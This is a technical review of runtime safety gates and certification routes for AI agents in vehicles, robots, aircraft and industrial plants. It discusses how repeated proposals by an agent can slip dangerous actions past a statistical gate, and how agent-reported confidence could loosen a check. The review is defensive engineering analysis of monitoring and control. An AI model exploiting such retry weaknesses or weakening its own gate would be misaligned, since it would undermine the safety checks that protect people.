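If a gate rejects an agent's proposal, the agent can propose something else. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that repeated attempts can defeat a gate that seems reliable when engineers test it on single actions.

Suppose the gate uses a statistical check, such as a learned classifier, that wrongly accepts any given dangerous action with probability 0.05. If the agent proposes k dangerous actions in a row and the check's errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

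1 − 0.95ᵏ,

or 40 percent for 10 attempts and 92 percent for 50. The agent does not have to be looking for a weakness, since ordinary retrying is enough.

The probability of at least one error depends on how the errors are related. If the check makes the same mistake on every attempt or on none, the probability stays at 5 percent. If the check never errs on more than one attempt, the probability reaches 50 percent after 10 attempts and 100 percent after 20. An engineer who knows only the error rate for single actions cannot tell which case applies.

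Wan and colleagues solve this by having the gate work out a set of permitted actions without relying on the agent's proposal. Engineers then have to bound the probability that this set contains any dangerous action, a condition Wan and colleagues call setwise soundness. An action counts as dangerous if it breaks the safety requirement or might leave the fallback unable to recover.

They prove that this probability is exactly the worst case over all possible agents. An agent that knew the true state of the system could choose any dangerous action in the set, but if the set contains none, no agent can get one past the gate, however often it retries. The guarantee therefore holds even if someone replaces the agent while the system is running.

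For a fixed list of 50 actions, engineers could hold the error rate for the whole set to 5 percent by reducing each action's rate to 0.1 percent, because 50 × 0.001 = 0.05. This does not work for an agent that can propose an unlimited number of actions. The gate in the braking example avoids the problem by calculating the permitted accelerations directly from distance and speed.

Every command must also go through the gate, and nothing the agent writes may loosen the check. The gate can safely narrow the permitted set to actions that the agent suggests. But if the gate skipped the check whenever the agent reported high confidence, an overconfident agent could get any command through.

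### Dividing 10⁻⁹ among the decisions

Over T decisions, Wan and colleagues bound the probability of an unsafe outcome by

α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η,

where αₜ is the highest probability that the permitted set at decision t contains a dangerous action. The last term, η, is the probability that the safety argument made at the design stage fails, for instance because the brakes are weaker than engineers assumed.

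An agent that makes 10 decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. To meet the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, each decision may contribute at most

10⁻⁹ ÷ 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴,

even if η is zero. By the rule of three, demonstrating such a rate would take about 10¹⁴ decisions without an error, or more than 340,000 years of operation. No statistical check of individual actions could be tested to that level.

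The way out is to make the check deterministic. At each moment, the sensor readings leave a range of states that the system might be in. If the gate permits only actions that are safe in every one of those states, its own calculation adds no random error. The bound then becomes

Γ + η,

where Γ is the probability that the true state falls outside the estimated range at any time during the period.

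Suppose the vehicle's sensor measures the distance to the wall as 50 metres, with an error of at most 4 metres. The gate must use 46 metres, the shortest possible distance, so it lets the agent keep its speed but not accelerate. If the error is at most 1 metre, the gate can use 49 metres and allow acceleration too. A better sensor makes the gate less restrictive, and the guarantee stays the same as long as the stated error is correct.

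This moves the statistical problem to state estimation, where engineers must still show that Γ and η together stay below 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a system estimates 13 quantities, each with an independent 95 percent interval, the probability that all 13 are correct is only 0.95¹³, or 51 percent. The intervals must also be valid whichever agent is in control. Intervals calibrated on journeys with one agent may be too narrow for situations that another agent steers the vehicle into. A physical limit on sensor error avoids this difficulty if the error never exceeds it.

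Wan and colleagues' result is valuable because AI developers often replace their models. Waymo's driving record supports only weak claims about rare failures after a software update, but a safety argument based on the gate remains valid for a new model. The new model affects how well the system does its job and how often the gate intervenes.

### Dry road or black ice

A gate cannot respond to a difference that its sensors do not detect. On ice, the vehicle in the example might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, so it would need 200 metres to stop instead of 40. If it maintained its speed until it was 100 metres from an obstacle, it could still stop in time on a dry road but not on ice.

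Wan and colleagues prove that any gate must satisfy

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

In this example, α is the probability that the permitted set contains a dangerous action when the road is icy, and β is the probability that the gate prevents the vehicle from keeping its speed when the road is dry. δ measures how different the sensor readings are in the two cases, from 0 (identical) to 1 (perfectly distinguishable).

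If the readings are identical on a dry road and on ice, a gate that permits the action 99 percent of the time on a dry road also permits it 99 percent of the time on ice. If δ is 0.2 and the gate permits the action 90 percent of the time on a dry road, α is at least 0.7. No algorithm can improve on this bound without new information, for example from testing the brakes.

The vehicle can still be safe if its operator keeps it off the road in freezing weather, or if the gate permits only speeds that are safe on ice. Otherwise the gate has to hand control to the fallback, which must then also work on ice.

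### When stopping is not safe

Wan and colleagues assume that a verified fallback exists, but some systems have no obvious one. A car that stops on a freeway may be hit from behind, and a chemical reactor may need cooling long after its feed has stopped.

The fallback can be an action other than stopping, such as a pull-up, as on the F-16, or an emergency cooling procedure. If it works only for a limited time, engineers must also verify what comes next. An aircraft with 30 minutes of fuel can circle safely only if it can also reach a runway within that time. The gate must keep the agent out of any state that has no verified fallback. If it can't, the agent should not control that part of the process.

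Proofs about fallbacks can also cover only a narrow range of situations. The guarantee that Bansal and colleagues use holds only if the sensors work and obstacles are stationary or moving away. It applies to a parked lorry but not to a pedestrian who steps into the road, and they describe crossing traffic as an open problem.

### Harm without a dangerous position or force

A care robot can film a resident in the bathroom without touching anyone or exceeding a speed limit. A gate that calculates distances and forces would not prevent this.

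Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that such an agent needs three separate checks. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms, bring water where needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

1. Before the robot moves, the first layer checks the plan against the caregiver's intentions, the rules and ethical limits. It rejects a route through a bathroom with the cameras on.
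2. The second layer uses sensor data to check whether conditions are ones the robot is approved for. It cancels the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
3. The third layer checks the robot's movements as they happen. It stops the robot when a resident enters the corridor and limits the force of its arm.

They argue that at least three layers are needed because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. The proof depends heavily on its starting requirements, including approval of the plan before any observation. The practical point is still sound, because a check on motion cannot establish that a caregiver is authorised to give an order.

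They illustrate the combined reliability with success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the three layers. However the failures are related, the probability that all three succeed is at least

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77.

If the first two layers filter out plans that would cause trouble later, the conditional probabilities might be higher, and the result could be 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857. Another of their formulas gives a lower bound of 0.830, which cannot be right because it exceeds the exact value of 0.826 they calculate from the same inputs.

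Even at 0.857, about one task in seven goes wrong in some way. These numbers are only illustrative, but there is no obvious way for the check on intentions to reach aviation's 10⁻⁹, because it has to interpret language. The agent can also make repeated attempts to pass this check, since the layers can send a rejected plan back for revision. The three checks take time, so Bensalem and colleagues limit the proposal to agents that plan slowly enough to wait for them.

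### Testing advice to plant operators

When an agent only advises an operator, no gate checks its recommendation before the operator decides. In *ADMITBench*, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) propose a test for such advice. They argue that a correct diagnosis is not enough, because an agent may recognise that a reactor is losing cooling and still recommend a dangerous response.

ADMITBench turns each answer into a structured record of the diagnosis, the proposed action and the evidence. It then applies five checks:

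- The record is complete and consistent with the description of the plant.
- The evidence is valid and up to date.
- The agent understands the hazard well enough to justify the action.
- Procedures and the agent's level of authority permit the action.
- A simulation or a set of rules predicts no unacceptable consequences over a fixed period.

An answer that fails any check receives no overall score. With ADMITBench's weights, an ordinary average would give 0.80 to an action that was perfect except that the agent had no permission to take it.

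The agent can answer correctly by recommending that the operator wait, verify a reading or call someone with more authority. In one distillation column case, the agent lacks the authority to intervene and has to escalate.

The first release covers a stirred-tank reactor and a distillation column. It contains no results for any model, so it does not yet show how often a correct diagnosis leads to unacceptable advice. Its verdicts also depend on how engineers describe each plant, because the checks cannot detect a hazard missing from the description.

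### A learned filter that misses its deadline

Engineers could also train a model to recognise hazards that are hard to express as formulas. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, built a filter for robot arms that accepts instructions such as "avoid the wine bottle". A neural network called a critic estimates how close the arm would come to breaking the instruction if it took the proposed action and then acted as safely as possible. If the estimate is that the arm would come too close, the filter replaces the action.

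The filter's speed depends on how it chooses the replacement. The simulated arm received 20 commands per second, which left 50 milliseconds for each. Using the action of a second network trained for safety took about 43 milliseconds in total, almost all of it to process the images and the instruction. In the main experiments, the filter generated many alternatives and, from those the critic rated as safe, chose the one closest to the original action. With 200 alternatives this took about 220 milliseconds, more than four times the limit, and a real process would not pause for the filter as the simulator did.

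Even the faster version has not been shown to meet a hard deadline. Its average step time was 43 milliseconds, measured over 100 steps on a powerful GPU, which leaves a margin of only 7 milliseconds.

Accuracy is a more serious problem. In 50 simulated scenes, an arm moving a block hit a forbidden object 76 percent of the time without the filter and 46 percent with it. The filter also cut the share of successful attempts from 100 to 40 percent. When the arm wiped a table, collisions fell only from 84 to 72 percent. When the filter received exact object positions instead of images, the collision rates were still 46 percent for moving the block and 48 percent for wiping the table, so poor vision was not the only cause.

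Choosing among many alternatives, like letting an agent retry, gives the critic more chances to approve a dangerous action. The evidence on whether this increased collisions is mixed. With exact positions, the selection step led to more collisions than the faster version when the arm wiped the table (48 percent against 38 percent), but fewer when it moved the block (46 percent against 60 percent).

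Using a general vision-language model as the judge would not yet solve the problem. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest overall accuracy of the eleven models that Tabbara and colleagues tested, but it recognised only 56 percent of the failures in still images. A learned filter can reduce harm that no other component addresses, but a conventional gate still has to enforce the limits that engineers can calculate.

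### Braking for a car in the next lane

A gate that intervenes too often makes the agent useless, and operators may switch the gate off. Bansal and colleagues showed this in a driving simulator with an earlier Simplex design, whose laser-based detector can determine that an obstacle exists but not which lane it is in.

The learned driving system was made to miss a stationary obstacle, and each test was run ten times. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned system hit it every time, and the Simplex design always stopped in time. When the obstacle was in the next lane, there was no danger of a collision, but the Simplex design still braked to a halt in nine of the ten runs.

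The new design lets the gate use the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are. The gate brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane. With this design, the car completed seven of the ten runs without a collision.

Safety engineers normally keep unverified information out of a gate. Bansal and colleagues argue that lane detection is acceptable because it is independent of obstacle detection, and because a car that misjudges its lane is already dangerous. They prove that the new design still protects against a failure of obstacle detection alone. But if both functions fail, the gate may place an obstacle in the wrong lane and ignore it, whereas the earlier design would have braked. A double failure may be more likely than Bansal and colleagues suggest, because in their test a single learned system produced both outputs from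 the same sensors.

The gate can also send the agent its reason for rejecting an action, so that the agent can plan a different one. In a second simulator, a planner that received obstacle positions this way completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. It succeeded when it began to change lanes before the car reached the point where the gate had to brake.

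## What aviation and industrial authorities accept

A verified gate lets engineers argue that a system is safe even if it contains a language model, but an authority still has to accept the argument. Aviation authorities faced a similar problem with multicore processors, on which a program's running time depends on what other programs are doing. They now have settled guidance for these processors, but their rules for learned components are mostly still proposals.

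### How multicore processors became acceptable

*AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), from the FAA, give almost identical guidance. Both apply to processors with at least two active cores if the hardware or any program on it has a development assurance level of A, B or C. The levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for functions with no effect on safety.

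The authorities call anything that lets one program disturb another an interference channel. Typical channels are a shared cache, shared memory and the interconnect that links the cores. An applicant for approval has to:

1. name the exact processor, its active cores, the programs it will run and any features that can change its behaviour during operation, such as power saving
2. choose and document the settings, including clock frequencies and the allocation of shared memory
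3. identify the interference channels and verify that the chosen countermeasures work
4. show that the programs' combined demands never exceed the available resources, even in the worst case
5. verify that every program works correctly and finishes in time with all the software running in its final configuration
6. test the exchange of data and control between programs
7. detect and contain failures inside the processor, if necessary with an independent "safety net" outside it.

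At level C, applicants can omit steps 4 and 7. They can also skip the analysis of interference channels if the programs don't need strict separation, but then they have to test everything together.

Suppose a braking task takes 1 millisecond when it runs alone on a four-core, one-gigahertz processor. It reads shared memory 10,000 times, and each read takes 20 cycles. The cores take turns, so each read may have to wait for one read from each of the other three cores. The total delay is at most

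10,000 × 3 × 20 = 600,000 cycles, or 0.6 milliseconds.

If the operating system allows each of the other cores only 2,000 reads while the task runs, the limit falls to

3 × 2,000 × 20 = 120,000 cycles, or 0.12 milliseconds.

The bound on the braking task is then 1.12 milliseconds, whatever the other programs do. When a platform enforces such limits on time and resources for all its programs, the authorities call this robust partitioning and let the applicant determine each program's worst-case execution time (WCET) separately. Without it, the applicant must determine the WCET by analysis for any program still exposed to interference, and confirm it by testing with all the programs running.

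The authorities do not assume that the first list of channels is complete. An applicant who discovers another channel later in the project must analyse it in the same way. The safety net is for behaviour that the analysis missed.

They also left out features they were not ready to assess. Neither document covers operating systems that move programs between cores during operation. The FAA excludes simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs several threads at once, because industry and authorities have too little experience with it. EASA excludes it because the issue is not specific to multicore processors. The objectives also do not apply to the interaction between a graphics processor (GPU) and the core that controls it if the two share no memory, cache or interconnect. An applicant who wanted to run a language model on a GPU would therefore find little in either document about the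 GPU's own timing.

### No known approval based on a pWCET

Neither authority mentions a probabilistic WCET (pWCET) in this guidance. There appears to be no public record of an aviation authority accepting one as certification evidence, but manufacturers seldom publish their certification files, so an unpublished case is possible. By contrast, Airbus meets certification objectives with bounds from aiT, AbsInt's static-analysis tool.

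An applicant could still propose a pWCET. EASA allows alternatives to its guidance if they meet the relevant requirements, provide an equivalent level of safety and receive its approval for the product concerned. There would be at least three difficulties:

- Both authorities define determinism as the ability to produce a predictable outcome, in a specific period of time, with repeatability. A processor with randomised caches has running times that vary by design. The applicant would have to argue that a time limit with a tiny exceedance probability is good enough.
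- The authorities consider simulations of a multicore processor's internal mechanisms less representative than tests on the processor itself. Wartel and colleagues obtained their bounds for the Airbus programs on a simulator, though later studies used real hardware.
- Authorities usually judge software by the rigour of its development, not by a failure probability. A figure of 10⁻¹⁵ per run has no obvious place in that process, and it would depend on the assumption that the test inputs were representative.

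### EASA's proposals for learned systems

EASA classifies aviation AI by how much a person can intervene. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels:

| Level | What the AI does | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | No direct contact with the system |
| 1 | Supports a person's perception or decisions | Decides |
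| 2 | Decides or acts automatically | Oversees the system |
| 3 | Operates automatically | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

The levels do not measure how directly a model controls the actuators. A language model that adjusts a conventional controller's settings every few minutes could be at Level 3 if nobody supervises it, even though a filter checks each setting.

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. They set general standards for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The comment period closed in March, and in September EASA had still not responded to the comments (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply these standards to particular areas of aviation. EASA planned to publish it in 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first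 regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

EASA's concept paper, a non-binding document that prepares future rules, goes further. The 2024 edition covered models trained in advance and frozen before approval. EASA (2026) released a draft of the next edition in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the opening chapters, reports that the draft also includes large language models. Developers could use off-the-shelf models only under strict limits on how critical the function is, and only after carefully evaluating their performance.

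For conventional software, engineers trace each part of the code to a requirement. They cannot do this for a model's weights, so EASA asks for other evidence:

- a description of the system's task and of the conditions in which it may operate
- training and test data that represent those conditions
- results showing that the model performs well on new data and tolerates disturbances
- a realistic role for the person, in abnormal situations as well as normal ones
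- a plan for detecting declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

The operational design domain describes the conditions in which a system is permitted to operate. As with the input region for a proof, ranges of numbers can largely define this domain for ACAS Xu, but not for an agent that reads free text. Engineers could list the types of document the agent may read, but no simple test can show whether a new message resembles those in the evaluation.

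The draft also lets developers collect evidence in "shadow operations", where a system runs in real conditions to gather data. Suppose an agent runs for a year on 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours, and its commands have no effect. If it makes no dangerous error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of

3 / 300,000 = 10⁻⁵ per hour,

which is 10,000 times aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure. Such a trial would also not show how the agent copes with the consequences of its own mistakes, because somebody else is flying the aircraft.

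The least demanding route to acceptance is for tools used on the ground. EASA proposes that an AI tool may need no qualification if an independent method fully verifies its output. This could apply to a language model that writes control code, if conventional methods check all the code before it runs. Without this check, engineers would have to qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk.

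### The FAA's roadmap and the industry standards

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. The FAA intends to proceed in small steps, start with lower-risk uses and rely on existing requirements where possible. It also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility for safety has to remain with people and organisations. The roadmap is a plan of work and contains no approval criteria.

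More detailed criteria should come from a joint standard by SAE International and EUROCAE, whose standards aviation authorities often recognise. It is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It describes a development process in which engineers set requirements for the data and the model, verify the trained model against them, and then verify its implementation on the target hardware. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard as still in development.

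The standards body ASTM International covers runtime assurance, the approach behind the Simplex architecture, in its practice F3269. Under F3269, the main evidence concerns the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. ASTM first published the practice in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and later extended it to aircraft systems in general. It is voluntary, so an applicant must still get the aviation authority to accept it for the project.

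| Document | Status in late 2026 | Models that keep learning in service | Generative models and language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's first proposed rules | Comments closed, no final rule | Not mentioned in EASA's summaries | Not mentioned in EASA's summaries |
| EASA's draft concept paper | Non-binding, comments closed | Earlier edition covered only frozen models | Language models included, with limits on criticality |
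| FAA roadmap | Published plan | Recognised as a separate problem | No approval criteria |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | In development | Outside the planned first edition | Outside the planned first edition |
| ASTM F3269 | Published, voluntary | Possible behind a suitable monitor | Possible behind a suitable monitor |

F3269 is the only one of these documents with a method engineers can use for an agent today, because the method does not depend on how the unverified component works. It requires a recovery function that is safe whenever the monitor might invoke it.

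### Industrial plants

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. They advise that AI such as large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions there. They also recommend human oversight and a way for the plant to keep operating safely when the AI fails.

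This advice has no legal force, and it does not exclude language models from plants altogether. An operator could use one to summarise alarms or search maintenance records. But if the operator relies on that summary to decide whether to shut down a reactor, the model is in effect influencing a safety decision. The boundary therefore depends on how people use the output as well as where the software runs.

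Functional safety in industry largely follows IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). A function that operates continuously may have the following rates of dangerous failure:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
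| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. This advice predates today's language models and covers only that use, so it is not a general ban. The numerical reliability target would be a greater obstacle. By the rule of three, even the lower end of SIL 1 would require about 300,000 hours of representative operation without failure, and that evidence would weaken every time the model changed.

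ISO and IEC addressed AI more directly in a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It divides AI technology into three classes: technology that existing functional-safety standards can cover, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no known method gives enough assurance. A small network with a few numerical inputs might belong in the second class. An agent that interprets free text and chooses its own tools would probably belong in the third, at least if the safety function relied on its answers. The report only offers guidance, so a plant cannot be certified against it.

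A plant can keep the model outside the safety function. For example, a separate trip system can shut down a burner when the pressure exceeds a limit, regardless of what the agent recommends. The trip system must then meet the required SIL, and the agent must be unable to disable it or change the limit.

### Exclusion or a route to approval

Grosvenor and colleagues want to keep language models out of consequential safety decisions. They argue that a model can be confidently wrong in conditions it was not trained on, and that its confidence cannot serve as an independent check because it shares the model's blind spots. In their system, learned models make proposals, a rules engine checks them, and the final decision rests on validated physics. Language models only help people state what they want and review evidence.

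The paper's account of the regulations is less convincing. The abstract states that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires this pattern", but the paper itself says its sources include a proposed rule, regulators' concept papers and an unfinished standard. The paper was also written by employees of the company that develops the system. EASA asks for evidence in proportion to the risk and does not mention requiring a separate monitor for every learned component.

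Tests of aviation knowledge also support caution. *Pre-Flight* (2026) contains 300 multiple-choice questions on airport ground operations, regulations and general aviation knowledge. The best model tested by July 2026 answered 82.7 percent correctly, up from roughly 75 percent for the best model in early 2025. Aviation professionals scored around 95 percent in an informal quiz with few participants. *Pre-Flight* discusses only uses that are not safety-critical. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of reliability in a safety function, since 300 correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 1 percent.

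Those who want a route to approval argue that excluding AI can also cost lives. EASA notes that some applications may bring safety improvements that conventional methods cannot achieve. Suppose crews mishandle a certain emergency and crash once in 10 million flight hours. An AI assistant prevents half of these accidents but causes another accident once in 100 million hours through bad advice. The accident rate changes from 10⁻⁷ per hour to

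0.5 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁸ = 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The assistant reduces accidents by 40 percent, but it causes failures ten times as often as aviation allows for a catastrophic failure condition. A conventional assessment counts only those failures. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's draft would give some credit for the benefit by lowering the required assurance level by one step. This would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, so the assistant would probably not qualify.

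The two sides disagree less about current uses than about future ones. A cockpit system that helps crews compare options in an emergency was one of ten finalists in an AI competition EASA held in September. Ryan reports that its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, stresses that the pilot remains the decision-maker. Grosvenor and colleagues would presumably accept an assistant that helps a crew review evidence. The two sides disagree about whether evidence about a model, such as its training data and test results, could ever justify letting it make a safety decision without an independent check. No known test of a language model comes close to providing such evidence where failures must be as rare as 10⁻⁹ per hour.

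### Listing what can vary

The authorities accepted multicore processors because applicants could list what made the timing vary and limit the effect of each item. The same steps can be tried on an agent:

| Step for a multicore processor | Counterpart for an agent | Can engineers do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the hardware and software | Fix the model, prompts, tools and serving software | Yes, if the supplier cannot change the model unannounced |
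| List the interference channels | List every source of text or data that reaches the model | Yes, though not everything a source might contain |
| Limit the effect of each channel | Limit how far each input can change the command | For free text, only with a check outside the model |
| Show that resources suffice | Cap tokens, model calls and tool times | Yes, on hardware with a known worst case |
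| Test with all software running | Test with everything that people, sensors and tools may send | Only for a sample |
| Contain remaining failures | Add a safety gate and a fallback | Where a safe fallback exists |

The precedent applies well to response time because engineers can put a limit on each of the few things that determine it: the number of tokens, the time per token, the queue at the server and the tools' delays.

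Listing the sources that can affect the content of an agent's answer is easier than bounding their effects. When another core reads memory, it delays the braking task by at most 20 cycles, whatever data it fetches, but there is no comparable limit on how much a sentence in a maintenance log can change the agent's next command. "Valve 3 was replaced" might leave the command unchanged, while "the labels on valves 3 and 4 are swapped" might reverse it. The second sentence should reverse the command if it is true, so engineers cannot solve the problem by making the model insensitive to its inputs.

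The multicore guidance excludes software that moves freely between cores, but an applicant may use a system that selects from configurations engineers have individually qualified in advance. As a similar compromise, an agent could choose among control settings that engineers have already verified, while ordinary software rejects anything else. Engineers would also have to verify the switches between settings, because some sequences of permitted ACAS Xu advisories still led to collisions.
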